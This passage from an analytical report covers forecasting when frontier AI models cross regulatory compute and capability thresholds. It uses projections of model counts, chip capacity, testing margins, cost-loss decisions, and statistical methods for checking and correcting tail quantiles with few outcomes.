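The US threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations in both California and New York, and California's total includes fine-tuning (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments signed in March (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws,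 but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises developers to prepare to comply unless Congress or the courts act.

Models have already crossed both thresholds. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and training Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. Regulators still need to forecast how many more models will cross them.

### A forecast of the number of models

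Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models, using these assumptions:

1. Total compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of the 6.3-fold growth in their data for 2017–2023 and another researcher's estimate of 3.4-fold, which they gave three times the weight.
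2. Developers use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest model of the year usually takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share about 90% of the training compute, those in the next tenfold band about 9%, and so on.

A program then draws models from each band until they use up the band's compute. Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs, and took percentiles of the counts. These are the medians, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

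| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

A cumulative count never falls, so its quantiles convert to dates in the same way as those of a record series. Suppose an agency has enough staff to oversee 100 models above 10^25 FLOP. If we interpolate linearly between the year-end figures, the 95% quantile reaches 100 in late August 2026 and the median reaches it in late July 2027. An agency that hired for the median date would have a 5% chance of running short of staff at least eleven months before that date.

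Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in the median forecast. That would keep a regulator's workload stable, but a model could drop out of scope without becoming less dangerous.

The evidence for the intervals is thin. They contained all twelve historical counts for three fixed thresholds in 2020–2023, but four of those counts were zeros that the method also estimated as zero. The input ranges came from the same years, so this was not a test on new data. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that they often had only six data points to set an interval. The largest of six independent values supports at most an 86% quantile, so the 95th percentile depends mostly on the distributions they assumed.

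A second forecast, based on the same database, shows how much those assumptions matter. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from spending on the largest training run and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. But its aggressive scenario, which assumes a boom in investment and many more developers near the frontier, projects 80, more than twice their 95th percentile. Epoch AI attached no probability to this scenario.

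### The count so far

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for that date, taken as halfway between two year-end figures, is 34. But Epoch AI could not rule out 22 more models. If all of them belonged on the list, the count would be 55, above the forecast's 95% line of about 46. We therefore can't tell from public data whether the forecast was accurate or much too low.

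The list has two models with numerical estimates of at least 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, released in July 2025, brings the count to three, which equals the 5th percentile of the forecast for the end of 2025. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could eventually provide a better count.

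### What chip orders reveal about training compute

Before training starts, a developer can calculate when its own model will cross a legal compute threshold, so it needs no statistical forecast. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and the length of the run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

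Outsiders can estimate how much computing capacity an AI company has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's was equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Outsiders can also check compute projections against physical limits, whereas forecasters of test scores have no comparable check. When Epoch AI added up all the training runs in its median and aggressive scenarios, it found that they would need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so it reduced the projected investment.

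But capacity sets only an upper limit on a training run. At the speed assumed above, 1.7 million chips could perform 10^26 operations in 41 hours and about 5 × 10^27 in 90 days. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. If the record had grown from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 in December 2023 at Epoch AI's long-run estimate of fivefold a year, it would have been about eight times as high by then.

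Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies used a lot of the missing compute on experiments to find better training methods. There may also be larger models that nobody outside the companies knows about, because many developers no longer disclose training compute.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which equals six months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. The estimates are also unsuitable for predicting benchmark scores from compute, because they are based on those scores.

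Growth in chip supply has slowed as well. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year while new capacity grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity would double every year, and that could not continue indefinitely.

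The slowdown also weakens the case for including the 6.3-fold rate in Kumar and Manning's average. Without that rate, their projected compute would grow 3.4-fold a year and be less than half as large after four years. Their upper line may therefore be too high, which is safer for early warning than being too low but could lead a regulator to hire too many people.

### A time-horizon forecast that depends on compute

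If compute growth slows, models may improve more slowly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on METR's time horizons.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may become harder to find as the algorithms improve. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, and the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then

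growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

where both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the time horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated c from OpenAI's history. They tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share training methods. On log scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between model families and benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

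They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% time horizon would reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80% success, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Allowing for the levelling-off lengthened the delays; for a one-week horizon at 50% success, the delay grew from two years to seven.

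Time horizons have since grown much faster than this model would predict. In OpenAI's data for 2018–2025, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so with c near 1, time horizons would double every six months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's capacity includes chips that serve its users, but something besides compute has probably sped up progress. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly excluded the possibility that AI would speed up research without more compute.

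A forecaster can still use such a conditional forecast by weighting it by the probability of a slowdown. Take the 27-hour record from November 2026 and a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours. Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months if compute growth continues and every 7.2 months if the rate of compute growth halves from today. The scatter around each trend has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, as in the earlier example.

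| Assumption about compute | 10% date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 6.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Growth rate halves | 13.4 months | 18.9 months |
| 80% chance that the growth rate halves | 9.2 months | 17.6 months |

An 80% chance of a slowdown delays the median date by eight months but the 10% date by only two and a half. The 10% date depends mostly on the 20% chance that growth continues, so even a probable slowdown is a weak reason to postpone preparations.

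### What the Code of Practice asks developers to forecast

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. The chapter therefore also uses risk tiers, which each company defines, usually by what a model can do.

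For each risk with such tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A developer could therefore submit a 10% date, a median and a 90% date, but it could also write "12 to 24 months" without saying how likely the crossing is to come before month 12. Nobody could check the coverage of such a range or use it to decide when to prepare. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks has a section for these estimates.

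Companies may also draw on joint forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view. Suppose five companies each report a 10% chance of reaching a tier within a year. The average is 10%, but the chance that at least one company reaches the tier is 41% if the outcomes are independent and 10% if one shared trend determines them all. A regulator who needs to know when the first such model will arrive should ask for the chance that at least one company will have reached the tier.

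### Tests at fixed intervals

A developer can test models often and treat a result somewhat below the threshold as a warning, instead of forecasting a date. The Code requires lighter tests at trigger points, which a company can define by time, training compute or stage of development. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for tests at every fourfold increase and every three months, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase.

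The margin has to cover both the wait until the next test and the time needed to prepare. If a company tests at every k-fold increase, effective compute grows g-fold a year, and preparation takes T years, the margin must be at least

k × g^T.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, the central estimate from Whitfill and colleagues. Effective compute then grows 17.5-fold a year, so it takes 7.5 months to cross a sixfold margin and 5.8 months to grow fourfold. If tests happen only at each fourfold increase, a model could pass the warning level just after one test, leaving 1.7 months to prepare after the next. Also testing every three months would raise that minimum to 4.5 months. With tests only at fourfold increases, guaranteeing six months of preparation would require a margin of about 17-fold.

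Fixed triggers have an advantage over a trend line because each test shows what the current model can do. Tests triggered by compute also become more frequent when developers scale up faster. But a margin stated in compute runs out sooner when growth speeds up. If the logarithmic growth rate doubled, the sixfold margin would last under four months. Choosing a margin therefore requires estimating an upper quantile of future growth, even if nobody publishes a forecast. METR's template calls for "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" but lets the developer decide what is appropriate.

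### When to start preparing

Suppose preparation costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the crossing came within the lead time, the time that preparation takes. Let p be the chance of a crossing within that time. A company that waits has an expected avoidable loss of pL, while preparing costs C whether or not the crossing comes. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C / L.

Meteorologists call this the cost–loss rule. If preparation costs $1 million and would avoid a $20 million loss, the ratio is 1 to 20, so the company should prepare once p exceeds 5%. That happens when the 95% line for the end of the lead time reaches the threshold.

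The next table applies the rule to the benchmark example from the start, where the median score is 25 today and rises 2.5 points a month, the threshold is 70, and preparation takes six months. A normal distribution centered on the median with a standard deviation of 13 points closely matches the 90% line near the threshold.

| Cost to avoidable loss | Line to use | Line reaches 70 | Start preparing |
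|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50% | month 18.0 | month 12.0 |
| 1 to 10 | 90% | month 11.3 | month 5.3 |
| 1 to 20 | 95% | month 9.4 | month 3.4 |
| 1 to 100 | 99% | month 5.9 | now |

Suppose the company's "95% line" is really the 85% line, so that outcomes exceed it 15% of the time instead of 5%. The true 85% line reaches 70 at month 12.6, so the company starts at month 6.6, about three months late. The chance that the crossing comes before the company is ready triples from 5% to 15%, and the expected loss rises from $1 million to $3 million. With the same miscalibration, the delay would be longer if the forecaster were more uncertain or the series rose more slowly. Individual forecasts for Cybench in the 2025 survey were apparently miscalibrated by a similar factor.

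An error in the estimated loss can matter as much as one in the forecast. If the avoidable loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $40 million, the right line could be anywhere from 90% to 97.5%, and the right starting date anywhere from month 5.3 back to month 1.8. Companies can estimate the cost of better security fairly closely, but most losses from a dangerous model have no precedent. For a very large loss, the rule gives a line of 99% or higher, and no AI series is long enough to estimate that line without assuming a shape for the tail.

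The rule also treats preparation as a single decision, but a company can wait a month and decide again. If it will have to buy the protection eventually, waiting saves only a month's interest on $1 million, or about $8,000 at 10% a year. Waiting also leaves the company unprepared for a crossing between months 6 and 7, which has about a 0.7% chance of happening. That adds an expected loss of about $130,000, so the company should start now instead of at month 3.4. The simple rule fits better when preparing early has a cost that waiting might avoid altogether, such as sales lost to a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary.

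A company may bear only part of the loss. If it would pay a tenth of the $20 million and ignores the rest, its ratio is 1 to 2, so it acts on the median and starts at month 12. For society, the ratio is still 1 to 20, which means starting more than eight months earlier on the same forecast. A regulator could remove this difference by specifying which quantile companies must act on, but the Code lets them submit a range of dates without a probability.

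## Checking and correcting a tail quantile with few outcomes

In the worked example with a $20 million loss, a company relied on a "95% line" that was really the 85% line and started preparing about three months late. A careful checker could have looked for the error beforehand by comparing earlier forecasts with outcomes, but would usually have missed it because AI series provide so few outcomes.

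### How many outcomes a verdict needs

The standard check is to count exceedances. *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995) treats them as independent draws, so their number follows a binomial distribution. In 20 independent forecasts, a correct 95% line has one exceedance on average. A rule that rejects the line after four or more exceedances would wrongly reject a correct line 1.6% of the time, but it would catch a line that is actually at the 85% quantile only 35% of the time.

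| True coverage of the "95% line" | Chance of rejection: 20 forecasts, 4 or more exceedances | Chance of rejection: 52 forecasts, 6 or more exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 13% | 42% |
| 85% | 35% | 81% |
| 80% | 59% | 96% |

A checker who accepts a false-alarm rate just under 5% needs 52 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the 85% line. Keeping the false-alarm rate near the original 1.6% takes about 75 forecasts, with rejection at nine or more exceedances. A single series with one separate year-ahead forecast per year would take 52 years to supply 52 outcomes. Quarterly forecasts would supply that many in 13 years, but they would test only the three-month line.

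Twenty forecasts without an exceedance can't reliably distinguish a correct 95% line from one that is too high. A correct line produces that result 36% of the time, and a line that is really the 99% line produces it 82% of the time.

Bank supervisors have trouble checking tail quantiles even with much more data. Banks forecast a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors compare it with 250 days of results. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a cut-off of five exceedances would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models whose true coverage is 98%. The committee, which sets international banking standards, therefore uses three zones: green for up to four exceedances, amber for five to nine, which the bank has to explain, and red for ten or more.

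With 20 forecasts of a 95% line, the same rule would start amber at three exceedances and red at six. A line that was really at 85% would land in green 40% of the time, amber 53% and red 7%. Reporting a zone is more honest than reporting pass or fail when the test is weak, though it doesn't make the test stronger.

Counting exceedances also often misses errors that change direction over time. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 1,000 samples of 250 daily returns with changing volatility. One incorrect model had the right average volatility but ignored the changes, so its quantile estimate was too high in calm periods and too low in turbulent ones. The exceedance count detected this error in only 21% of samples, and a test that also looked for clusters of exceedances detected it in 25%.

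### Overlapping forecasts and related benchmarks

These sample sizes assume independent outcomes. Because year-ahead forecasts made every month overlap, sixty of them cover only about six separate years.

Adding benchmarks helps even less. If the exceedances of n forecasts have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. Suppose a shared trend again produces 80% of the variance in forecast errors. For 95% lines, ρ is then about 0.47, and 20 benchmarks forecast for the same date count as only two independent outcomes. No number of extra benchmarks would raise the figure above 2.1. The test with a cut-off of four would also reject correct lines about 9% of the time instead of 1.6%, because a single fast year could cause all four exceedances.

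AI benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks those models shared. Forecast errors may be less correlated than the scores themselves, because a forecast already includes the expected common trend. But an unexpected change in that trend would affect nearly every benchmark.

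### Good coverage with a bad tail

Coverage can be right on average but wrong on individual benchmarks, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the quarterly tests on open-weight models, the share of later models above the 98% lines averaged 1.6% across the six benchmarks. That is close to the 2% target, so someone who saw only the average would have trusted the mathematics line, even though far too many models exceeded it.

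Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proposed checking the tail separately. Choose a high level t, and let F be the forecast distribution. The occurrence condition is that outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply, so that the ratio

(share of outcomes above t) / (average forecast probability of exceeding t)

is close to one. The severity condition concerns how far outcomes go beyond t. For each outcome y above t, compute

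z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the outcome's percentile within the forecast's own upper tail. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of a score above 70 and a 3% chance of a score above 80. If the score turns out to be 80, z is (0.97 − 0.90)/0.10, or 0.7. When most values of z are near 1, outcomes that pass the threshold tend to pass it by more than forecast. A developer planning for two thresholds, one just above the other, would then have less time between them than expected.

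Both conditions are necessary. A forecaster can give the right chance of exceeding 70 but far too low a chance of exceeding 85. A forecaster can also get the shape of the tail exactly right but give the tail half the probability it should have.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared a weather model with two statistical corrections of it, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. Overall, both corrections looked far more reliable than the original model. For heavy rain, the extreme value forecasts were well calibrated, but the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated because their tails were too light. The logistic forecasts' average score was still about 1% better, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked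 the forecasts that were miscalibrated for heavy rain.

Records can be even harder. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared three-day temperature forecasts for 2022 with local heat thresholds. In the main European physics-based forecast, temperatures above the local 90th percentile occurred 1.14 times as often as predicted, and temperatures above the historical record 1.48 times as often. A statistically corrected version looked well calibrated overall, but records occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted. For the AI model WeatherNext 2, records occurred about 0.97 times as often as predicted. Good calibration at moderately high levels is therefore weak evidence of good calibration for records, which include every new crossing in frontier AI.

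### Why scoring only the surprises misleads

Checking an early-warning forecast only on the crossings that came early can mislead, even though those are the cases that matter. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simple simulation. One forecaster knows the true mean of each outcome and predicts it. Another knows it too but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast, where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

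| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the true mean | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always adds 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerated forecasts are about four times as inaccurate over all outcomes, but they score better on the largest 5%. Likewise, a review that looks only at an AI milestone that arrived early will favour whoever always predicts early arrival. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate, because nobody checks an exaggerated forecast unless the extreme event occurs.

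The remedy is to choose the threshold before seeing the outcomes and score every forecast made for it, including those where nothing happened. Wessel and colleagues did this by taking their heat thresholds from the climate of 1979–2017. For a threshold t, a suitable score is the threshold-weighted CRPS,

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, taken over all x above t,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance of exceeding the threshold pays a penalty when the outcome stays below it, so constant alarm no longer wins.

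### Recalibrating the tail directly

If a check finds a fault, forecasters can also use past outcomes to correct it. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) fits two corrections, one for each of Allen and colleagues' conditions. One adjusts the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold, and the other reshapes the distribution above it. Values below the threshold keep their relative probabilities.

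They tested the method on eight standard datasets, with the threshold at the 90th percentile. Their measure of tail miscalibration fell from 17.4 percentage points to 13.6. Recalibrating the whole distribution reduced it only to 16.5, because that correction mostly fitted the many ordinary outcomes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) instead builds the two conditions into training, which requires access to the model. In Shahroudi and Kull's comparison, adding a tail-calibration term to the training loss reduced miscalibration to 15.0 points.

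With few exceedances, the correction can do harm. In Shahroudi and Kull's simulations, it sometimes made forecasts worse that had been right to begin with. Their error bound explains why. With 95% confidence, the estimated shape of the tail is within

√(ln 40 / 2m)

of the true shape, where m is the number of past exceedances. Twenty outcomes and a 90% threshold give two exceedances, for which the bound is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting within 0.1 takes 185 exceedances, or about 1,850 outcomes. This is a worst-case bound and typical errors are smaller, but it leaves no doubt about the scale of data required.

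Shahroudi and Kull reduced the harm by shrinking the correction towards no change when exceedances were scarce. With two exceedances, this leaves the forecast almost unchanged. The method also assumes that past and future forecasts have the same kind of error. If progress speeds up, even a well-estimated correction reflects forecast errors made under the old trend.

### Conformalized quantile regression

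Conformal prediction avoids any assumption about the shape of the errors. To correct a 95% line, the forecaster fits a quantile regression to part of the data and uses it to forecast n outcomes that were not in the fit. The error for each is

e = outcome − forecast line,

which is positive for an exceedance. The forecaster sorts the errors from lowest to highest and takes the one whose rank is 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. Adding this error to the next forecast gives the corrected line. If exceedances were too common, the line rises, and if nearly all outcomes were far below it, the line falls.

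With 19 past errors, the required rank is 19, which is the largest error. With 18, the required rank is still 19, which exceeds the number of errors, so the method can only return an infinite line. The same rank limit kept METR's yearly gains from supporting a 90% quantile.

If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next outcome has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the corrected line. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the trend model is wrong. But this probability is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the forecaster might have drawn. If the errors are also independent, there is a 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, chance that a particular corrected line covers less than 90% of future outcomes.

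A break in the trend violates exchangeability. In the METR example, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings around the 7-month trend, the largest of 19 errors is typically about 1.1 doublings, so the corrected 95% line is about 1.1 doublings above the trend. If the doubling time then falls to 4 months, the median outcome a year later is 1.3 doublings above the old trend, and about 60% of outcomes would exceed the corrected line.

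### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the line after every outcome. Let α be the intended exceedance rate, here 5%, and α_t the rate that the forecaster currently aims for. After each outcome, the forecaster sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the outcome exceeded the line and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. An exceedance lowers α_t, which raises the next line. Each outcome below the line moves α_t back up by a nineteenth as much.

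The method has a remarkable guarantee. Whatever the outcomes do, including a change of trend, the share of exceedances in T outcomes differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting rate of 5% and a step of 0.05, this bound is 20/T after T outcomes. After 1,000 outcomes, the exceedance rate must be within two percentage points of 5%. After 20 outcomes, it must be within 100 percentage points, which is true of any exceedance rate.

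The method can also meet its long-run guarantee with useless forecasts, because no outcome can exceed an infinite line. With the same settings, one exceedance lowers the target rate from 5% to 0.25%. A finite 99.75% line requires 399 past errors, so a forecaster who uses only the latest 19 gets an infinite line. It stays infinite for the next 19 outcomes, nearly five years of quarterly forecasts, until the target rate returns to 5%. A step of 0.005 makes the target rate change less after each outcome but raises the bound to 191/T.

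For early warning, the bigger problem is that the quantile line rises only after an outcome has exceeded it, so the guarantee does not cover the next break. The French electricity forecasters who made similar corrections in 2021 had new prices every day, but a year-ahead forecast gets its first outcome after twelve months. A benchmark may produce only one exceedance that matters, and it may be the threshold crossing itself.

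### A conformal test on missing AI scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested conformal intervals on AI benchmark scores, but not on forecasts of future scores. Only 23% of the cells in their table of models and benchmarks contain a published score. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the rest from a level for each model, a level for each benchmark and two shared factors. When they hid known scores, half of the program's predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden score.

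To set an interval, they estimated how risky each prediction was. Predictions were riskier when several methods disagreed, or when a model or benchmark had few known scores. They divided past errors by this risk, took the 90th percentile of the results and multiplied it by the risk of the new prediction. The 90% intervals were about 27 points wide. If the errors are symmetric, the upper end is the 95th percentile, 13 or 14 points above the prediction.

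In a separate test, they measured the coverage of 80% intervals on 23 benchmarks with many scores. They hid ten scores on each benchmark and varied how many of its other scores the program could use.

| Known scores on the benchmark | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.9% | 32 points |
| 10 | 79.8% | 25 points |
| 15 | 80.0% | 23 points |
| 20 | 79.8% | 23 points |

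The coverage is almost perfect, but the design makes that likely. The hidden scores come from the same table and period as the scores used to set the intervals, so they are close to exchangeable. The widths are more informative. Even with 20 other models' scores on a benchmark and the model's own results on other benchmarks, an 80% interval spans nearly 25 percentage points.

Filling gaps is much easier than forecasting because the model already exists and its other scores show how capable it is, while a forecaster of next year's record has no scores from next year's model. Errors in gap-filling also differ from cell to cell, whereas a wrong forecast of general progress shifts all the predictions for next year's scores in the same direction.

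One of their tests does follow release order. For 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, they predicted scores using only the scores of models released earlier and a few scores from the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error because revealed scores count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten revealed, almost half of its errors were automatically zero. They also report no interval coverage for this test, so we don't know whether the intervals would have held for new models. Predictions for the newest third of models were worse when the program had learned from the oldest third than from the middle third, so the age of the data matters.

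### Extrapolating beyond the highest observation

Conformal methods can't place a finite line above the largest past error. Extreme value theory can, by assuming a shape for the tail. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. It has a scale s and a shape ξ (xi), and the τ-quantile is

q = u + (s/ξ)[(p/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1],

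where p is the share of outcomes above u. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, in which very large values remain possible. With a negative ξ the tail has an upper limit, and at zero the formula becomes u + s ln(p/(1 − τ)).

Suppose a forecaster has 40 past errors for a benchmark, four of them above 10 points, and estimates a scale of 5. If the shape parameter ξ is zero, the 99% quantile of the error is 21.5 points. The standard error of ξ is roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of exceedances, so with four it is 0.5. Moving ξ one standard error down or up changes the quantile to 16.8 or 31.6 points. If the score rises by 2.5 points a month, the warning date varies by about six months across that range, even with the scale held fixed.

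The rainfall forecasts that used an extreme value distribution succeeded under much better conditions than AI forecasters have. Allen and colleagues fitted them to 20 years of twice-weekly forecasts, about 2,000 for each station and lead time. Because an AI series passes each level only once, a forecaster would have to apply the method to forecast errors or monthly gains and assume that future errors or gains come from the same process. If progress accelerates, the whole distribution of gains shifts, so a tail fitted to earlier data can be precise and still far too low.

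### Pooling benchmarks on one ability scale

A forecaster can also combine many short benchmark series into a longer one. The capability scale built by Ho and colleagues assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

σ(a_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is a sigmoid, C_m is the model's ability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and a_b the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Scores near zero on a hard test and near 100% on an easy one say little about ability, but the two tests together place a model on the scale. The forecaster extrapolates ability and converts its 95% line into a score, adding some spread because the formula doesn't fit every benchmark equally well.

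Pooling tests reduces measurement noise and avoids the ceiling of any single test. Frontier ability grew by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval is for the average past slope, and pooling doesn't add years in which the slope could have changed. As a hard case, Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and their forecast fell slightly below what followed.

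The method also assumes that one number captures ability. If a new training method improves only mathematics, a line based on general ability will be too low for mathematics. Ho and colleagues also think their estimates probably overstate the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models have done well. If the estimated difficulty is 0.2 units too high, the forecast date for a score of 50% is more than four months too late at the average growth rate.

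Pooled data can at least help forecasters notice a break. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But their method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just sped up, and that a real acceleration always triggers the alarm. After an alarm, that chance rises only to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or about 23%.

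On the real data, the method found that growth was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. The alarm threshold was a factor of two, so one of the clearest accelerations on record would not have triggered it. A yes-or-no alarm does not register such a near miss, whereas a probability of a break can rise gradually.

### Giving the next break a probability

None of these corrections allows for a change that hasn't happened yet. A mixture of trends, like the one for METR's 8-hour crossing, can. If π is the probability of a break, the forecast distribution is

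F(y) = (1 − π)F_old(y) + πF_new(y),

where F_old continues the current trend and F_new follows a faster one. The forecaster has to average the probabilities, not the quantiles. Take the benchmark from the worked example, and give a 20% chance that its median now gains 5 points a month instead of 2.5. After six months the two 95% lines are at about 61 and 76. Their weighted average is 64, but the correct 95% line of the mixture is at 67.

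The next table shows when the 95% line of this benchmark reaches the threshold of 70, depending on whether a break is already under way or may come later. As before, a break doubles the monthly gain. In the last column, it can start at any time.

| Probability of a break | Already under way, with this probability | Still to come, with this chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | month 9.4 | month 9.4 |
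| 10% | month 7.6 | month 8.8 |
| 25% | month 6.4 | month 8.0 |
| 50% | month 5.5 | month 7.2 |

A 10% chance that the break has already started brings the date forward by almost two months, three times as much as a 10% yearly chance of a future break, because a later break has less time to raise the score before it reaches the threshold. For thresholds several years away, the future break would matter much more.

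Past data hardly constrain the yearly probability of a break. METR's series covers about seven years and has one widely accepted break. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, one break in seven years is compatible with a yearly probability anywhere from below 1% to 49% (a 90% interval), which covers almost the whole table.

Comparing trend models doesn't give the number either. Epoch AI repeatedly left out parts of its data and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. A forecaster could reasonably mix the surviving curves, but the share of trials a curve wins depends on how well it predicted past scores and isn't the chance that progress will follow it next year.

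The size of the break is also a judgement. Given a 10% chance that the break had already started, a tripling of the monthly gain to 7.5 points would put the date at about month 5.6, compared with 7.6 for a doubling.
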